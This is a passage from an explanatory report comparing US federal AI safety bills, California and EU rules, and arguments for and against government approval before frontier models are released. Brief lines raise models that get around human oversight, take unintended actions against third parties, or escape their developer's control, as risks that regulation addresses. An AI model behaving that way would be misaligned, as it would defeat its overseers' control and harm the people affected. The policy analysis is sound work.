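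Because the California and EU rules overlap, a company can write one policy for both. OpenAI's frontier governance framework covers "catastrophic" risks under California's law and "systemic" risks under the EU's. It applies to released models and to some internal uses where a model might get around human oversight.

The federal government also has some influence without a statute. Companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent evaluators, and the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) suggest in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the Trump administration's current approach already amounts to approval before release. If so, a statute would mainly add a rule that outsiders could read and a later administration could not simply drop.

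### Three federal proposals

None of the three proposals was law as of December 4, 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Subject | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
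| Form | Revised House bill | Senate bill | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| When the government can act | It can block a dangerous model | A model needs approval before release | Evaluators test models before internal or public use, and the commerce secretary can block a release |
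| Federal safety standards | None that are binding | Conditions for a license | Standards that models must meet |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to the old Milestone B rule, because a model could not be released until the government approved it. The FRONTIER Act would give the regulator a power to block, which works only if the regulator notices the danger and acts. If the regulator were short of staff or unsure about the evidence, a model could go ahead under the FRONTIER Act but would have to wait under the MONITOR Act.

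This difference also affects whether a waiver is needed. An official who can only block releases can let a model through by doing nothing. Under a licensing system, Congress would have to decide whether a model that fails the standard could still be released for an urgent purpose, and who would learn about the exception. Hashim and colleagues mention no waiver in any of the three proposals.

The SAFE AI Act covers more of a model's development than the others. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, require limits on how fast a company's models gain abilities, as well as meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

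The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. OpenAI's models went from the High to the Critical level in cybersecurity in seven months, so the capabilities that regulators need to test could change considerably before then.

Suppose an assessor working inside an AI developer thinks a new model can break into a power company's computers, but the developer disagrees and wants to release it. At present, the assessor could publish a warning, possibly without the supporting evidence. California could seek a penalty if the release violated the developer's own framework. The European Commission could require the developer to withdraw the model from the EU market. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would need federal approval before releasing the model. Under the SAFE AI Act, government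 evaluators would have tested the model before the developer's staff started using it.

The proposals could still change a great deal. Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules with national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, so the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. A separate Senate draft in September would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

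AI companies are also trying to influence the result. Anthropic circulated a draft bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

### Arguments for and against a government gate

The main argument for a government gate is that developers have a conflict of interest. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations asked Congress to let the government set binding safety standards and to require independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency shows outsiders only what the companies allow. Anthropic's redactions and OpenAI's limits on access support this point, even though both companies let in more outsiders than any law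 required.

A law would also apply to careless companies. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues that legislation should require independent monitors at all AI companies. If only one company delays a model, it may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. This risk was one of Anthropic's reasons for relaxing its commitment to pause. A rule that delayed both companies under the same conditions would reduce it.

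Opponents can reply that the government may have too few experts to make good decisions. The people best able to test advanced models often work for the developers or for a few small nonprofits, one of which, METR, is already assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI. A regulator might need to hire from the companies to understand the evidence, and might then inherit their assumptions. The Institute for Security and Technology is more optimistic. It notes that there are only about five frontier developers and suggests that a government body could assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private auditors could.

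Premature rules could also enforce the wrong tests. Singer and colleagues argue that acting early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave the public exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later rules. Their concern about acting early is a good argument against writing today's test scores into a statute, since two of OpenAI's hacking tests became too easy within months. It is less persuasive against giving a regulator the power to stop a model, because the regulator could update its tests without a new law.

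Delay can harm safety as well as business, because a gate that keeps a hacking model from attackers can also keep it from defenders. A regulator could reduce this harm by approving limited access for defenders, which Anthropic gave voluntarily with Claude Mythos Preview.

Foreign competition is a harder problem. A US gate could keep a foreign company from selling access to an unapproved model in the United States, but not from developing it or offering it elsewhere. If a foreign developer published a model's weights, Americans could download them and run copies that no regulator could recall. Holding back a US model would then do less to prevent misuse, and could leave US companies and the military with weaker tools than their rivals.

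How much this matters depends on the kind of danger and how close the rivals are. If a foreign company is about to release an equally capable hacking model, a long US delay may mostly hurt defenders. If the nearest rival is a year behind, the delay gives defenders a year to repair their software. The argument is also weaker for accidents during development, because a US model that escapes its developer's control can do damage whether or not a foreign company has built a similar one.
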